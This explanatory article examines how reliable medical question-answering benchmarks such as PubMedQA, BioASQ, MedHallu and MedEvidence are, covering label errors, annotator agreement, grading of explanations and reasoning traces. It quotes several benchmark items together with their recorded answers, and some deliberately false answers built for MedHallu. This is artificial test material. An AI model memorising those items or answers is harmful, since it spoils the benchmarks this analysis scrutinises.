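BioASQ's answers can also become outdated, because experts can use only the articles that exist in the year they write the question. Krithara and colleagues acknowledge that later articles may be relevant too. A question from 2014 about whether a drug works stays in the training set with its 2014 answer, so a model that draws on newer trials can be marked wrong for giving the current answer.

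## What the written explanations add

Both benchmarks include prose alongside the short answers, called the long answer in PubMedQA and the ideal answer in BioASQ. A model can easily get a yes/no question right by luck, so it would be useful if the prose could show whether the model understood the study.

PubMedQA's long answer states a paper's conclusion but not the reasoning behind it, so it is not an explanation in the usual sense. In the statin item, it leaves out the two percentages and the p-value, and it does not discuss whether a retrospective review of 203 patients' records can support the claim.

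Some long answers do not answer the question. One item in PQA-A asks whether hidradenitis suppurativa, a chronic skin disease, is a systemic disease that often comes with other illnesses. The stored answer is that the researchers had not checked whether their control patients were free of the disease. This is a limitation of the study, and the program that split the abstract probably mistook it for the conclusion.

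### Long answers as training material

Jin and colleagues used the long answers to give their models a second task during training. Their main model, BioBERT, converts the question and context into one list of numbers, which it uses to calculate a probability for each of yes, no and maybe. The training loss for this step, L_QA, is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability.

The second task starts from the same list of numbers. For every word in a fixed vocabulary, the model estimates the probability that the word occurs in the long answer. This is a "bag of words" prediction, because it ignores the order of the words and how often each one appears. The loss is

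L_BoW = −(1/N) × Σ [bᵢ log b̂ᵢ + (1 − bᵢ) log(1 − b̂ᵢ)]

where N is the size of the vocabulary, bᵢ is 1 if word i occurs in the long answer and 0 if it does not, and b̂ᵢ is the model's estimate. If a word does occur, an estimate of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum and an estimate of 0.1 adds 2.30. The total loss is

L = L_QA + β × L_BoW

where β sets the weight of the second task. The model needs the long answers only in training. At test time it reads the question and context and gives a label as usual.

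To predict that a conclusion will contain "reduce" or "no", a model has to extract information from the results, which should also help it choose the label. But it can predict many other words from the topic alone. An abstract about statins will usually have a conclusion containing "statin", whatever the study found. The bag of words is also the same for "A works better than B" and "B works better than A".

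Jin and colleagues combined this with training in several phases, because PubMedQA's three parts differ so much in size and quality:

1. Train BioBERT on 200,000 questions from PQA-A, with their contexts.
2. Train a separate copy of BioBERT to label PQA-U. This copy reads long answers instead of contexts, first in PQA-A and then in PQA-L. Keep only its most confident labels. (β is 0 here, since the model already has the long answer in front of it.)
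3. Train the first model further on PQA-U, with contexts as input and the labels from step 2 as the correct answers.
4. Finish with the 450 training questions from PQA-L.

Step 2 is pseudo-labelling, in which one model's answers serve as training labels for another. The table shows what each part of the schedule contributed to BioBERT's test-set scores, with and without the word-prediction task.

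| Training data | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Macro-F1 without | Macro-F1 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PQA-L only | 56.98% | 57.28% | 28.50% | 28.70% |
| PQA-A, then PQA-L | 66.90% | 67.24% | 46.16% | 46.21% |
| PQA-U, then PQA-L | 66.08% | 66.44% | 50.84% | 51.41% |
| All three mixed together | 66.44% | 66.66% | 47.25% | 46.70% |
| All three in sequence | 67.66% | 68.08% | 52.41% | 52.72% |

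Training on the additional questions raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points, while training the model to predict words from the long answers added less than half a point in every row of the results table. The long answers were more useful as the source of the PQA-U labels. Adding PQA-U to the training sequence raised macro-F1 from 46.16% to 52.41%, probably because PQA-U contains "maybe" answers and PQA-A does not.

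### Whether a gain of 0.42 points means anything

The best model's accuracy rose from 67.66% to 68.08%, a gain of about two questions out of 500. At that accuracy, the standard error from the choice of 500 questions alone is about two percentage points, five times the gain. Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise, but even if they differed on only two questions and one model got both right, the result would be no more surprising than two coin tosses landing the same way.

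The overall pattern is better evidence. Jin and colleagues compared accuracy and macro-F1 with and without word prediction for four models, each under five training schedules, which makes 40 comparisons. They report that word prediction helped in 28, although the figures in their results table give 27. If word prediction made no difference and the comparisons were independent, 28 or more improvements would occur less than 1% of the time. However, the comparisons are far from independent, because all 40 use the same 500 questions, and accuracy and macro-F1 come from the same runs.

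The effect also depended on the model. BioBERT improved in nine of its ten comparisons, while the simplest model, which used only word-frequency statistics, improved in three. The explanations probably helped the stronger models of 2019 slightly, but a test of 500 questions is too small to measure the benefit.

Giving the model the conclusion to read had a much larger effect. BioBERT reached 80.80% accuracy from the question and the long answer, nearly 13 points above its best score from the context. The medical student who could see the conclusion scored 90.4%. The conclusion usually contains the answer, so the gain doesn't make it a good explanation. BioBERT still got about a fifth of the answers wrong, which shows that a model of its kind can have trouble extracting the answer even from the paper's own summary. This model also produced PQA-U's labels, so many of them must be wrong, although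 keeping only the most confident ones should have reduced the share.

### How BioASQ's experts grade paragraphs

BioASQ scores systems' written answers separately from their exact answers. Its experts grade each submitted paragraph on four criteria: precision (whether the content is relevant and correct), recall (whether anything necessary is missing), repetition and readability. A system that correctly answers "yes" but misdescribes the evidence can therefore get full marks for the exact answer and poor marks for the paragraph. Scoring against PubMedQA's labels can't reveal this difference.

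The drawback is that experts have to grade the explanations by hand. In 2026, Phases A+ and B attracted 560 submissions for batches of 60 to 80 questions. If every submission had included a paragraph for every question, the experts would have had about 39,000 paragraphs to grade. Nentidis and colleagues were still waiting for the manual grades when they published their overview in September 2026, months after the test.

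Synergy, the BioASQ task for open questions, uses a simpler measure, which is whether the expert who asked the question would accept a system's paragraph as a reference answer. According to Nentidis and colleagues, systems produced at least one such paragraph for 35 of 74 questions (47%) in 2025. In 2026 they did so for 48 of 66 (73%). Better models may explain part of the rise, but the questions were different, seven teams took part instead of five, and a question counts if the expert accepts any one of the submitted paragraphs.

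Language models could do the grading instead, but they don't reliably agree with experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found 13 studies that reported correlations between models' scores and experts' scores. These ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. Many of the lower ones came from open-ended counselling and from grading clinical text on several criteria at once, much as BioASQ's experts do. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists and models compared the same pairs of answers to clinical questions. The models generally ranked the same system first as the specialists did, but they ordered the others differently and reported more extreme differences. A jury of several models had an average correlation with the specialists of −0.067, which is effectively none.

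*PubMed Reasoner* (2026), a system that searches PubMed before answering, scored 78.32% on PubMedQA with a GPT model. When the system used a Gemini model, language models acting as judges rated its explanations above those of Gemini 2.5 Pro on soundness, use of evidence, clinical relevance and trustworthiness. The win rate rose by 14.2% to 17.2% on each criterion. Such similar gains could mean that the system improved evenly, or that the judges' ratings on all four criteria reflected one general preference.

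### Conclusions and ideal answers as reference texts

*MedCite*, one of the systems that look up their own evidence, has a model write a full answer as well as a yes or no. It then compares the full answer with a reference answer using two automatic measures. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, and MAUVE compares the statistical distribution of a set of generated texts with that of the references.

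Neither ROUGE-L nor MAUVE is a good measure of whether an answer is correct. If someone changed "reduce" to "increase" in the conclusion about statins, 13 of its 14 words would still match, for a ROUGE-L score of 93%. A correct paraphrase, such as "Patients on these drugs had fewer rhythm problems", would score close to zero. In *MedCite*'s results for GPT-4o on PubMedQA, a method that added citations after the answer had a higher MAUVE score than *MedCite*'s method (61.7 compared with 52.3) but lower accuracy (50.6% compared with 75.6%).

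The more informative part of *MedCite* is its evaluation of citations. The system links each statement in an answer to PubMed documents, and a language model judges whether they support the statement fully, partly or not at all. Citation recall is the share of statements that are fully supported by their cited documents taken together. Citation precision is the share of citations that at least partly support their statement. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 84.36% on BioASQ and 86.48% on PubMedQA with GPT-4o, and 71.74% and 68.60% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

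Medical doctors judged some of the same pairs of statements and documents. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The doctors had a kappa of 0.83 with each other on full support and 0.66 on individual citations. The best automatic judges reached 0.62 and 0.54 with the doctors, and GPT-4o reached 0.41 on both. These values are moderate, though *MedCite* describes the agreement as good.

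When Llama 3 answered BioASQ questions without searching first, it had 71.36% accuracy and a citation recall of 59.05%. When it searched first, accuracy rose to 82.85% but citation recall fell to 49.01%. *MedCite* explains this by noting that a citation can support a statement that doesn't answer the question. Citation recall only measures whether each sentence has a source, so it doesn't show whether the sentences justify the yes or no.

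### MedHallu's invented answers

The most direct reuse of the long answers is *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models can recognise false ones. It takes all 1,000 questions from PQA-L and 9,000 from PQA-A and treats their long answers as true. For each question, a language model then writes a plausible but false answer, known in this field as a "hallucination".

1. Qwen2.5-14B, a model from Alibaba, received the question, the context and the true answer. It wrote a false answer of about the same length, choosing one of four kinds of error: misreading the question, leaving out essential information, getting a biological mechanism wrong, or inventing methods or data.
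2. Three other models saw the true and the false answer side by side, without the abstract, and chose the more accurate one. The false answer had to fool at least one of them. If it fooled all three, Pandit and colleagues classed the item as hard.
3. Another model checked that the two answers did not mean the same thing.
4. If an answer failed, the system revised it using feedback from a language model. After repeated failures, it kept the false answer most similar to the true one.

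The tested models then had to say whether a given answer to a question was a hallucination. GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.737 overall and 0.625 on hard items without the abstract, and 0.877 and 0.811 with it. Nine smaller general models averaged 0.533 without the abstract and 0.784 with it. When models could also answer "not sure", GPT-4o's F1 without the abstract rose to 0.795, but the model gave a definite answer to only 33.9% of the questions.

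For comparison, a program that always answers "hallucination" would have an F1 of 0.667 if half of the answers are false, as the design suggests. GPT-4o's 0.625 on hard items is below that, and so is the average of the smaller models without the abstract. Three of the tested models had also served as the filter in step 2, so the dataset favours questions that at least one of them had already got wrong. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the test is still used in *Medmarks* (2026), an open collection of medical benchmarks.

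A score means less if some of the false answers are true. Pandit and colleagues' example of missing information is the answer "Penicillin kills bacteria" to the question of how penicillin treats strep throat, and that answer is true. The check in step 3 doesn't exclude such cases because it rejects a false answer only if it and the correct answer imply each other, and an incomplete answer doesn't imply the complete one. Detection was worst for this type of error, at 54%, against 76.6% for invented data. Pandit and colleagues conclude that partial truths are harder to detect than fabrications, but some of the "errors" may be models accepting a true statement.

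The category labels are doubtful as well. Misreading the question accounts for 76% of the dataset and is defined as leading to an irrelevant answer. But one false answer in this category is relevant. The answer is that treating *Helicobacter pylori* infection lowers sperm motility in certain infertile men, the opposite of what the study found.

The item on hidradenitis suppurativa has an unsuitable long answer. According to the false answer, patients had higher rates of smoking, joint disease and abnormal blood fats than "a validated control group". The true answer on record is only that nobody had validated the controls, so it contradicts only the word "validated". The item counts as hard. A model with good knowledge of this disease might accept the false answer because the rest of it is plausible.

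### Reasoning traces for training

Since about 2024, developers have trained many models on reasoning traces, which are written-out steps that lead to an answer. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test for models that check reasoning step by step, uses PubMedQA as one of its seven sources. It classes PubMedQA among the datasets that have no reasoning text, despite PubMedQA's long answers.

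Zheng and colleagues first had GPT-4o-mini answer every question eight times and kept the questions it got wrong at least half the time. Three stronger models then took turns writing a step-by-step analysis of each remaining question, with up to five attempts, until one reached the recorded answer. That analysis served as the correct one. Language models then inserted errors of 14 types, and 86 physicians reviewed the results. The finished test has 6,500 questions and 113,910 labelled steps.

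For PubMedQA, this selection can favor reasoning that supports a debatable label. A model may keep getting a question "wrong" because the question is difficult or because its label is debatable, as with the item on counting follicles, whose recorded "maybe" conflicts with the paper's conclusion. If a question with a debatable "maybe" passes the filter, the procedure rejects every trace that ends in "yes" and keeps the first one that reaches "maybe". The physicians may catch some of these cases. Zheng and colleagues measured physician agreement (a kappa of 0.69) only on questions from a source with expert-written reasoning, so there is no such figure for PubMedQA.

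Checking reasoning traces by their final answer is common, but it can be a very weak filter. In *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025), the check discarded under 5% of the traces. The model that wrote them had received the correct answer in its instructions, so passing the check is little evidence that the reasoning is sound. For its own medical cases, *MedCEG* (2025) also extracted the key evidence from the source papers and measured how much of it appeared in the generated reasoning, which averaged 82% over 1,000 cases. The same check would be possible for PubMedQA, where every item comes with a source abstract. It would detect missing evidence but not invented evidence.

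The same weakness affects reinforcement learning when a model is rewarded for each correct answer. *Gazal-R1* (2025) calls this "false positive verification", because sound and nonsensical reasoning earn the same reward. PubMedQA has only three possible answers, and "yes" is correct more than half the time, so bad reasoning is much more likely to reach the right answer there than on an exam question with four or five options. Rewarding individual steps would fix this, but *G3PO* (2026), which combines several kinds of reward, could not do so for medical questions because it had no step-level labels for them. Zheng and colleagues had released a training set with such labels for 6,870 questions earlier that year. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 86.6% on their measure of step checking, against 75.4% for the best of 20 models that had only received instructions. The trained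 model still missed nearly half of the cases in which a trace skipped a necessary earlier step.

### Telling sound reasoning from a lucky yes

Zheng and colleagues give an example of a right answer with a bad explanation. The fifth step of the trace contains an invented blood test result, and later steps rely on it, but the final diagnosis, a type of tumour called immature teratoma, is correct. Neither the answer nor a reference text that states only the diagnosis would reveal the error. The error was inserted on purpose, so the example doesn't show how often models make such errors by themselves.

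PubMedQA's conclusions can be used to catch some bad explanations. One question is whether meropenem reaches equivalent concentrations in plasma and in the fluid between cells. The drug peaked at 40.7 mg/L in plasma and 13.6 mg/L in the fluid, but the conclusion is only that the concentration in the fluid was significantly lower. Different models could all answer "no" to this question and give different explanations.

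| Explanation | Checked against the conclusion | Checked against the context |
|---|---|---|
| The peak in the fluid was a third of the peak in the plasma. | agrees | agrees |
| The fluid contained more of the drug than the plasma did. | error found | error found |
| The lowest values were 13.6 mg/L in the fluid and 40.7 mg/L in the plasma. | agrees, error missed | error found |
| The filtering machine takes the drug out of the tissue before it reaches the blood. | agrees, error missed | cannot tell |

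An evaluator can therefore use the conclusion to check the direction of a result, and often the outcome and patient group too. This catches the second model, which a yes/no score would have counted as correct. Checking the third model's figures requires the context, which every PubMedQA item includes. The fourth explanation is about a mechanism that the study did not measure, so judging it takes medical knowledge from elsewhere. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a checking model for such cases that searches the medical literature while it reads a trace, then gives a verdict and a written critique.

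Readers would need a step-by-step rationale to judge how a model got from the numbers to the label. It would have to identify the relevant results, compare them, and explain why the comparison justifies yes, no or maybe. Many PubMedQA items are open to dispute at the last step. For example, the conclusion of the family-meetings trial is compatible with both "no" and "maybe", so a rationale would have to justify choosing one of them.

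## What annotators and physician reviewers reveal about the labels

Two medical students agreed on PubMedQA's labels, so the students' accuracy is the best evidence of how much to trust the labels. Jin and colleagues kept each student's first answers and scored them against the final labels on the 500 test questions.

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text available | question, context and conclusion | question and context |
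| Accuracy | 90.4% | 78.0% |
| Questions missed | 48 | 110 |
| Macro-F1 | 84.2% | 72.2% |

Annotator 1 only had to reduce each written conclusion to yes, no or maybe, but still missed 48 questions, almost one in ten. Many of those 48 conclusions probably fit more than one label. Annotator 1's macro-F1 is also lower than the accuracy, which suggests that many of the errors involved the rare "maybe" class. For example, an F1 of about 93% for yes and no and about 67% for maybe would produce both figures.

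### How often the students agreed

Jin and colleagues do not report how often the students' first answers matched, but their figures narrow the range. When the first answers matched, that answer became the label, so every answer marked wrong in the table comes from a disagreement. In most disagreements, one student's answer was marked wrong. Both were marked wrong only if the students settled on the third option, for instance if one had said yes, the other no, and they agreed on maybe.

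Given the 48 and 110 misses, the students' first answers differed on at least 110 test questions and at most 158, the sum of the two. They therefore matched on between 68.4% and 78.0% of the questions.

Two people who gave PubMedQA's three answers at random, in the proportions of the final labels, would agree about 43% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is roughly 0.44 to 0.61 for the dataset's annotators. The doctors who checked citations for *MedCite* had a kappa of 0.83 on whether sources fully supported a statement, but they all read the same documents. Only one of PubMedQA's two student annotators saw the abstract's conclusion, so their kappa reflects that difference as well as any vagueness in the questions.

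Annotator 2, who had not read the conclusion, prevailed in as many as 48 disagreements. This fits the written criteria, which base the label on a paper's experiments and results rather than its authors' summary. The final labels are therefore not simply one-word versions of the conclusions.

### The estimate that 1% of the labels are wrong

Jin and colleagues recognised that their procedure records a wrong label whenever both students make the same mistake. They wrote that the rate of these errors "could be as low as 1%", and explained in a footnote that this is roughly half the product of the two students' error rates.

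1. Annotator 1 missed 9.6% of the questions and annotator 2 missed 22.0%.
2. If their mistakes are independent, both students are wrong on 0.096 × 0.22 = 2.1% of the questions.
3. Each question has two wrong answers. Students who choose between them at random pick the same one half the time, which leaves 1.06%, or about five of the 500 test questions.

Jin and colleagues measured the error rates in step 1 against labels that the same two students had settled, so the rates leave out cases where both students made the same mistake, which the calculation is supposed to count. If the students had made the same mistake on 50 test questions, all 50 wrong answers would have become labels, none would have counted as an error for either student, and the estimate would still be 1%.

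The two students' errors are also unlikely to be independent. Both read the same context and followed the same criteria, so a misleading phrase in the abstract could cause both to make the same mistake. If annotator 2 also got wrong every question that annotator 1 got wrong, the same arithmetic would give 4.8%, or 24 questions.

Halving the product in step 3 is the most favourable choice. If one wrong answer is more tempting than the other, the students will pick the same one more often. With an 80 to 20 split, they would do so 68% of the time, and the estimate would rise to 1.4%.

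The calculation also leaves out mistakes made in discussion. The students discussed between 110 and 158 of the test questions. If 5% of those discussions ended in the wrong answer, that would add six to eight wrong labels, more than the five in the original estimate.

"As low as 1%" accurately describes a best case, but it would be a mistake to quote it as PubMedQA's error rate. The two students' figures are compatible with an error rate several times higher, and measuring the actual rate would require readers who had no part in setting the labels.

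### Why 78% is not a ceiling

Developers often compare their models with annotator 2, a single medical student who answered each question once and scored 78.0%. With 500 questions, the 95% confidence interval for that student's score runs from about 74% to 82%.

Jin and colleagues call their human figures lower bounds because they had the resources to test only single annotators. They cite the work on Natural Questions, a Google dataset of real search queries, in which a group of annotators together did significantly better than one person. Voting cancels out individual mistakes. If three readers each had 78% accuracy and made mistakes independently, at least two of them would be right on about 88% of the questions.

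However, annotator 2 had an advantage over a new reader, having helped to settle the labels and prevailed in up to 48 disagreements. Annotator 2 would have scored between 68.4% and 78.0% if annotator 1's first answers had been used as the labels. An equally able outsider might therefore score below 78%, though a panel of experienced physicians might score well above that.

Some questions may be impossible to decide from the context, and voting can't fix errors on those because even a group of experts can only guess at the recorded answer. The 12-point gap between the two students suggests that such questions exist but doesn't prove it, because the students differed in ability as well as in what they could read. A cleaner test would have had several people answer from the context alone, and again after reading the conclusion.

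The question about follow-up after abnormal smear tests is a likely example, because only the conclusion makes clear whether reminders count as "follow-up recommendations". A wrong answer to such a question is weak evidence that a reader interprets results poorly.

A model that scores above 78% has therefore beaten one student's first attempt. It has not reached the limit of what the test can measure, which is unknown and depends on how many labels are wrong and how many questions the context leaves open.

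### Wrong, ambiguous and overstated answers

A capable reader can lose marks on PubMedQA for reasons that need different fixes. The label may be wrong, the question may have more than one defensible answer, or the label may accurately reflect a claim that the study's data do not support.

The question about counting follicles before fertility treatment seems the most likely to be mislabeled. The recorded answer is "maybe", although the researchers concluded that the count was the better predictor. If independent readers agreed that the answer is yes, changing the label would correct the error.

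The question about the trial of family meetings for caregivers is ambiguous. The recorded "no" follows the criteria, but the confidence interval is so wide that "maybe" is also defensible. Changing the label to "maybe" would be no fairer, since readers who chose "no" would then be marked wrong. It would be fairer to accept both answers or leave the question out of the score.

Physicians have the same difficulty even when the instructions are clear. In a pilot study for *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (2018), two board-certified radiologists judged 552 pairs of statements, marking whether one was definitely true, maybe true or definitely false given the other. Most of their disagreements were between "definitely true" and "maybe true". One radiologist would think of what is generally the case, while the other would think of the assumptions behind it. The clinicians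 concluded afterwards that the guideline was clear.

PubMedQA's criteria for "maybe" are meant to prevent this, but the students still had to decide when a qualification in an abstract amounted to a mixed result. Better instructions would reduce such disagreement, but the radiologists' experience suggests some would remain.

The label on the statin item reflects an overstated result. The surgeons wrote that statins "seem to reduce" atrial fibrillation, which is a causal claim. Their evidence came from old patient records, and patients already taking statins may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their heart rhythm. The label "yes" accurately records the surgeons' conclusion, but it is too strong as a statement about the drug.

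Researchers who study medical publishing use the term "spin" for wording that makes a result look stronger than the data support. An abstract can contain spin without stating anything false, for example by emphasising a secondary outcome when the main one showed no effect, or by describing an association in causal language.

Spin can enter a PubMedQA item in two places. Annotator 1 read the conclusion, so an exaggerated one could influence the label directly. The same authors also wrote the context, choosing which results to report and describing most of them in words, so removing the conclusion doesn't remove their interpretation. Annotator 2's independent reading offers some protection, because a student who looked only at the results could object to a conclusion that went beyond them. This may explain some of the disagreements that annotator 2 won.

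Changing the label of an item whose study overstates its conclusion would change the purpose of the benchmark. PubMedQA tests whether a model can identify what a study found, and its labels generally follow the study's own conclusion. Models therefore usually do well by accepting every abstract and can lose marks for doubting a weak study. Testing whether they can recognise weak evidence requires a benchmark with different answers.

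### MedEvidence's separate classes for uncertainty

One such benchmark is MedEvidence, which Polzak, Lozano and colleagues built from Cochrane reviews for *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025). It has 284 questions from 100 reviews. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. A model reads the studies the reviewers relied on and has to reach the same conclusion they did.

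The table shows when the three question writers used each of the five possible answers, and which label a single study with the same result would probably get under PubMedQA's criteria.

| MedEvidence answer | When it applies | Probable PubMedQA label |
|---|---|---|
| higher or lower | the reviewers state a difference, even a hedged one ("may reduce") | yes, or no if the effect runs against the title |
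| no difference | the reviewers state that there is no difference, or no significant difference | no |
| uncertain effect | the reviewers analysed the data but were too uncertain to judge the effect | usually no |
| insufficient data | no study gave enough data for an analysis | no equivalent |

PubMedQA's "no" covers both a finding that a treatment makes no difference and a finding that the data can't settle the question, which MedEvidence separates. A doctor might abandon a treatment in the first case but wait for a larger trial in the second.

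PubMedQA's "maybe" marks mixed results, so it differs from MedEvidence's "uncertain effect". MedEvidence doesn't need a class for mixed results, because each question concerns one outcome and one comparison.

A question about COVID-19 in schools shows the difference. It asks whether infections were higher, lower or the same when pupils and staff who had been in contact with a case took daily tests and kept attending, compared with isolating for ten days. The Cochrane reviewers considered the effect uncertain because many test results for staff were missing, with data from only 76% of the schools that used isolation and 83% of those that used daily testing. The confidence interval was also wide and included no effect.

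All 24 models that Polzak and colleagues tested got this question wrong. DeepSeek V3, the most accurate overall, answered "no difference" and cited a rate ratio of 0.96 for symptomatic infections, although the question was about all infections. The models had access to the full article, which contained the data on all infections.

The reviewers' objection to the confidence interval applies equally to the family-meetings trial, which PubMedQA labels "no". A model that learned to answer as the Cochrane reviewers do would be marked wrong on that question, and one that learned PubMedQA's criteria would be marked wrong on the COVID-19 question.

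Models can also make the opposite mistake. Another question that all 24 models missed asks whether leaving drains in place after surgery affects how often pockets of lymph fluid form in the short term. One of the two trials reported more complications with drains but less free fluid (18% of patients against 36%), and the other found no significant difference. The reviewers pooled the trials and concluded there was no difference. DeepSeek V3 treated the evidence as conflicting and answered "uncertain effect".

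### Whether models doubt weak findings

DeepSeek V3 answered 62.4% of the MedEvidence questions correctly, and GPT-4.1 answered 60.4%. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. The pattern of errors is more useful. Models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower", somewhat worse on "no difference" and "insufficient data", and worst on "uncertain effect", which they rarely chose and often confused with "no difference".

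Accuracy was also higher when the reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain. Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models, unlike human experts, lack scepticism towards low-quality findings. To test whether instructions would help, they told the models to summarise each study's design and population and grade its evidence before answering. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence. Five of the weakest models improved, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by almost 20 percentage points.

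The conclusion is plausible, but some of its support is weaker than it looks. When the evidence is poor, the answer is nearly always "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data", so a model that avoids those two answers will do badly on low-certainty questions however it treats weak studies. Polzak and colleagues also found that DeepSeek V3 scored 92.5% when all the individual studies agreed with the review and 41.2% when none did. But they measured agreement by having DeepSeek V3 answer from one study at a time. If a question has only one study, "full agreement" means that the model had already answered correctly from it.

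There is no human score for comparison. The reviewers' conclusion is the correct answer by definition, and nobody tested whether other physicians with the same studies would reach it. The two students' record on PubMedQA suggests that some probably would not. Only 114 of the 329 source articles were available in full, and the rest were abstracts. DeepSeek R1 scored 4.8 percentage points higher when it had the full texts.

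MedEvidence's five answer classes make it possible to express uncertainty, but somebody still has to decide where each class ends. If the reviewers wrote "no significant difference", the answer is "no difference", even if they might as easily have called the result uncertain. Hedged findings count as "higher" or "lower", much as PubMedQA counts "seems to reduce" as yes. Where reviewers reported a difference but were very uncertain about it, Polzak and colleagues discarded the conclusion as ambiguous.

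MedEvidence does not directly test for spin, which would require versions of the same abstract that report the same results in different words, so that any change in a model's answer must come from the wording. But its results suggest that a model that reads PubMedQA abstracts well may still accept weak findings too readily.

### The physician review in Medmarks

In 2026, a practising physician reviewed samples from PubMedQA and three exam-based sets for *Medmarks*, an open collection of medical benchmarks. The physician judged whether each question was clear and gave enough information to be answered, and whether the answer options were correct and clinically appropriate.

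The exam-based sets had serious faults. One MedMCQA question asks for the correct angle of a dental blade, but its four answer options are the letters A, B, C and D. A MedQA question refers to an electrocardiogram that is not included. For one question in CareQA, a set of healthcare exam questions, the physician reviewer accepted surgical drainage as the treatment for an infected swelling near the anus but noted that the patient also needed antibiotics.

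The physician flagged four items from PubMedQA.

| PubMed number | Question | Physician's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 25429481 | Are reasons why erupted third molars extracted in a public university in Mexico? | malformed, meaning unclear |
| 25440451 | Do youth walking and biking rates vary by environments around 5 Louisiana schools? | not relevant to medical practice |
| 25428423 | Does [Descriptive study of healthcare professionals' management of tick bite]? | not a sentence |
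| 25423540 | Do a critical analysis of secondary overtriage to a Level I trauma center? | not a question |

These examples very probably come from PQA-A, whose questions a program made from statement titles. They would be alarming if they came from PQA-L, the 1,000 expert-labelled questions. But PQA-L contains only titles that already had a question mark, and no researcher would have titled a paper "Do a critical analysis of secondary overtriage".

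The original titles support this. The dental article is *Reasons why erupted third molars are extracted in a public university in Mexico* (2014). PQA-A's rule moves "are" to the front of a title, but here the program took it from the middle of a clause, so the resulting question made no sense. The article on trauma centres, *A critical analysis of secondary overtriage to a Level I trauma center* (Tang, Hashmi and colleagues, 2014), concerns patients whom other hospitals transferred unnecessarily. Its title has no verb, so the program presumably mistook a noun for one and added "Do".

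The question about Louisiana schools is at least grammatical. The Safe Routes Partnership, an American organisation that promotes walking and cycling to school, lists the article as "Youth Walking and Biking Rates Vary by Environments Around 5 Louisiana Schools". Adding "Do" to the start of this title gives the question that the physician saw. The square brackets in the item about tick bites are another sign of automatic conversion. PubMed puts brackets around titles it has translated into English, and the program left them in.

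The article numbers fit as well. All four lie within a range of about 17,000, and PubMed held more than 25 million references when Jin and colleagues built the dataset. If articles were spread evenly over the numbers, a range that size would contain about one article from PQA-L and about 140 from PQA-A. Jin and colleagues also publish the article numbers for the 500 test questions, so anyone can check a flagged item.

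*Medmarks* itself scores models on the 500 expert-labelled test questions, so the physician's four examples are weak evidence of how reliable those scores are. The review also can't provide an error rate for PubMedQA, because the report on it omits how many questions the physician read and how many passed.

The examples do matter for other uses of PubMedQA. Models trained on PQA-A learn partly from questions that make no sense. MedHallu, the test of whether models can recognise invented answers, took 9,000 of its 10,000 questions from PQA-A, and *Medmarks* uses all 10,000. If many of MedHallu's questions are malformed, its scores partly reflect how well models guess what those questions were meant to ask.

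The objection about clinical relevance differs from the other three because it does not make any label wrong. How children get to school is a reasonable subject for public health research, and PubMedQA's titles are research questions, which need not help a doctor treat anyone. The objection would also apply to some expert-labelled items, such as the one on how the lace plant makes holes in its leaves. The objection is still a good reason not to treat a PubMedQA score as a measure of clinical skill.

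### What an independent relabelling would involve

MedQA has had a more careful review. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), Google researchers asked raters to check MedQA's American exam questions for missing information, wrong labels and ambiguity. The raters first saw a question and its four options without the recorded answer. They could select more than one option or reject them all, and they reported whether information was missing and whether having it would change their answer. They then saw the recorded answer and could disagree with it.

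The researchers combined the ratings by majority and by unanimous vote, and recalculated their models' accuracy after removing the questions with each kind of fault. Collecting a blind answer first matters because people who already know the official answer tend to find reasons for it. PubMedQA's annotator 1 could see the abstract's conclusion when labeling.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable relabelling of PQA-L. The same method would suit it with a few changes:

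1. Several physicians read the question and the context, and select every answer they could defend. If most of them select two answers, the item is ambiguous.
2. They say whether the context is enough to decide. If not, the item can't fairly test a model that sees only the context.
3. They read the conclusion and answer again. A change of answer shows what the conclusion added.
4. They judge whether the reported results support the conclusion. This step, which the MedQA study did not need, would identify overstated findings.
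5. They see the recorded label and accept or reject it. If they reject it after steps 1 to 3 raised no problem, the label is probably wrong.

This would be a modest project, taking 125 hours of work if three physicians each spent five minutes on each of the 500 test questions. It would replace the 1% estimate with a measured error rate and give a human score from people who had no part in setting the labels.

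## Model scores when the abstract is supplied

Accuracy in the reasoning-required setting, PubMedQA's official test, rose quickly until the end of 2022 and has hardly changed since. The table lists each score with the number of points its 95% confidence interval extends either way. The rows up to 2023 are included for historical context.

| Date | Model | Accuracy | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | BioBERT | 68.1% | ±4.1 |
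| December 2022 | Flan-PaLM | 79.0% | ±3.6 |
| 2023 | BioGPT-Large | 81.0% | ±3.4 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 75.2% | ±3.8 |
| 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | 81.8% | ±3.4 |
| September 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 74.8% | ±3.8 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | 78.2% | ±3.6 |
| September 2026 | Jev 1.13 | 78.4% | ±3.6 |
| October 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | 78.4% | ±3.6 |
| October 2026 | Li's model (4 billion parameters) | 79.6% | ±3.5 |

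The newest results come from two papers. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and TypeSafe AI's Jev, which returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, tested Google's open model Gemma 4 and a much smaller model that Li trained on PubMedQA.

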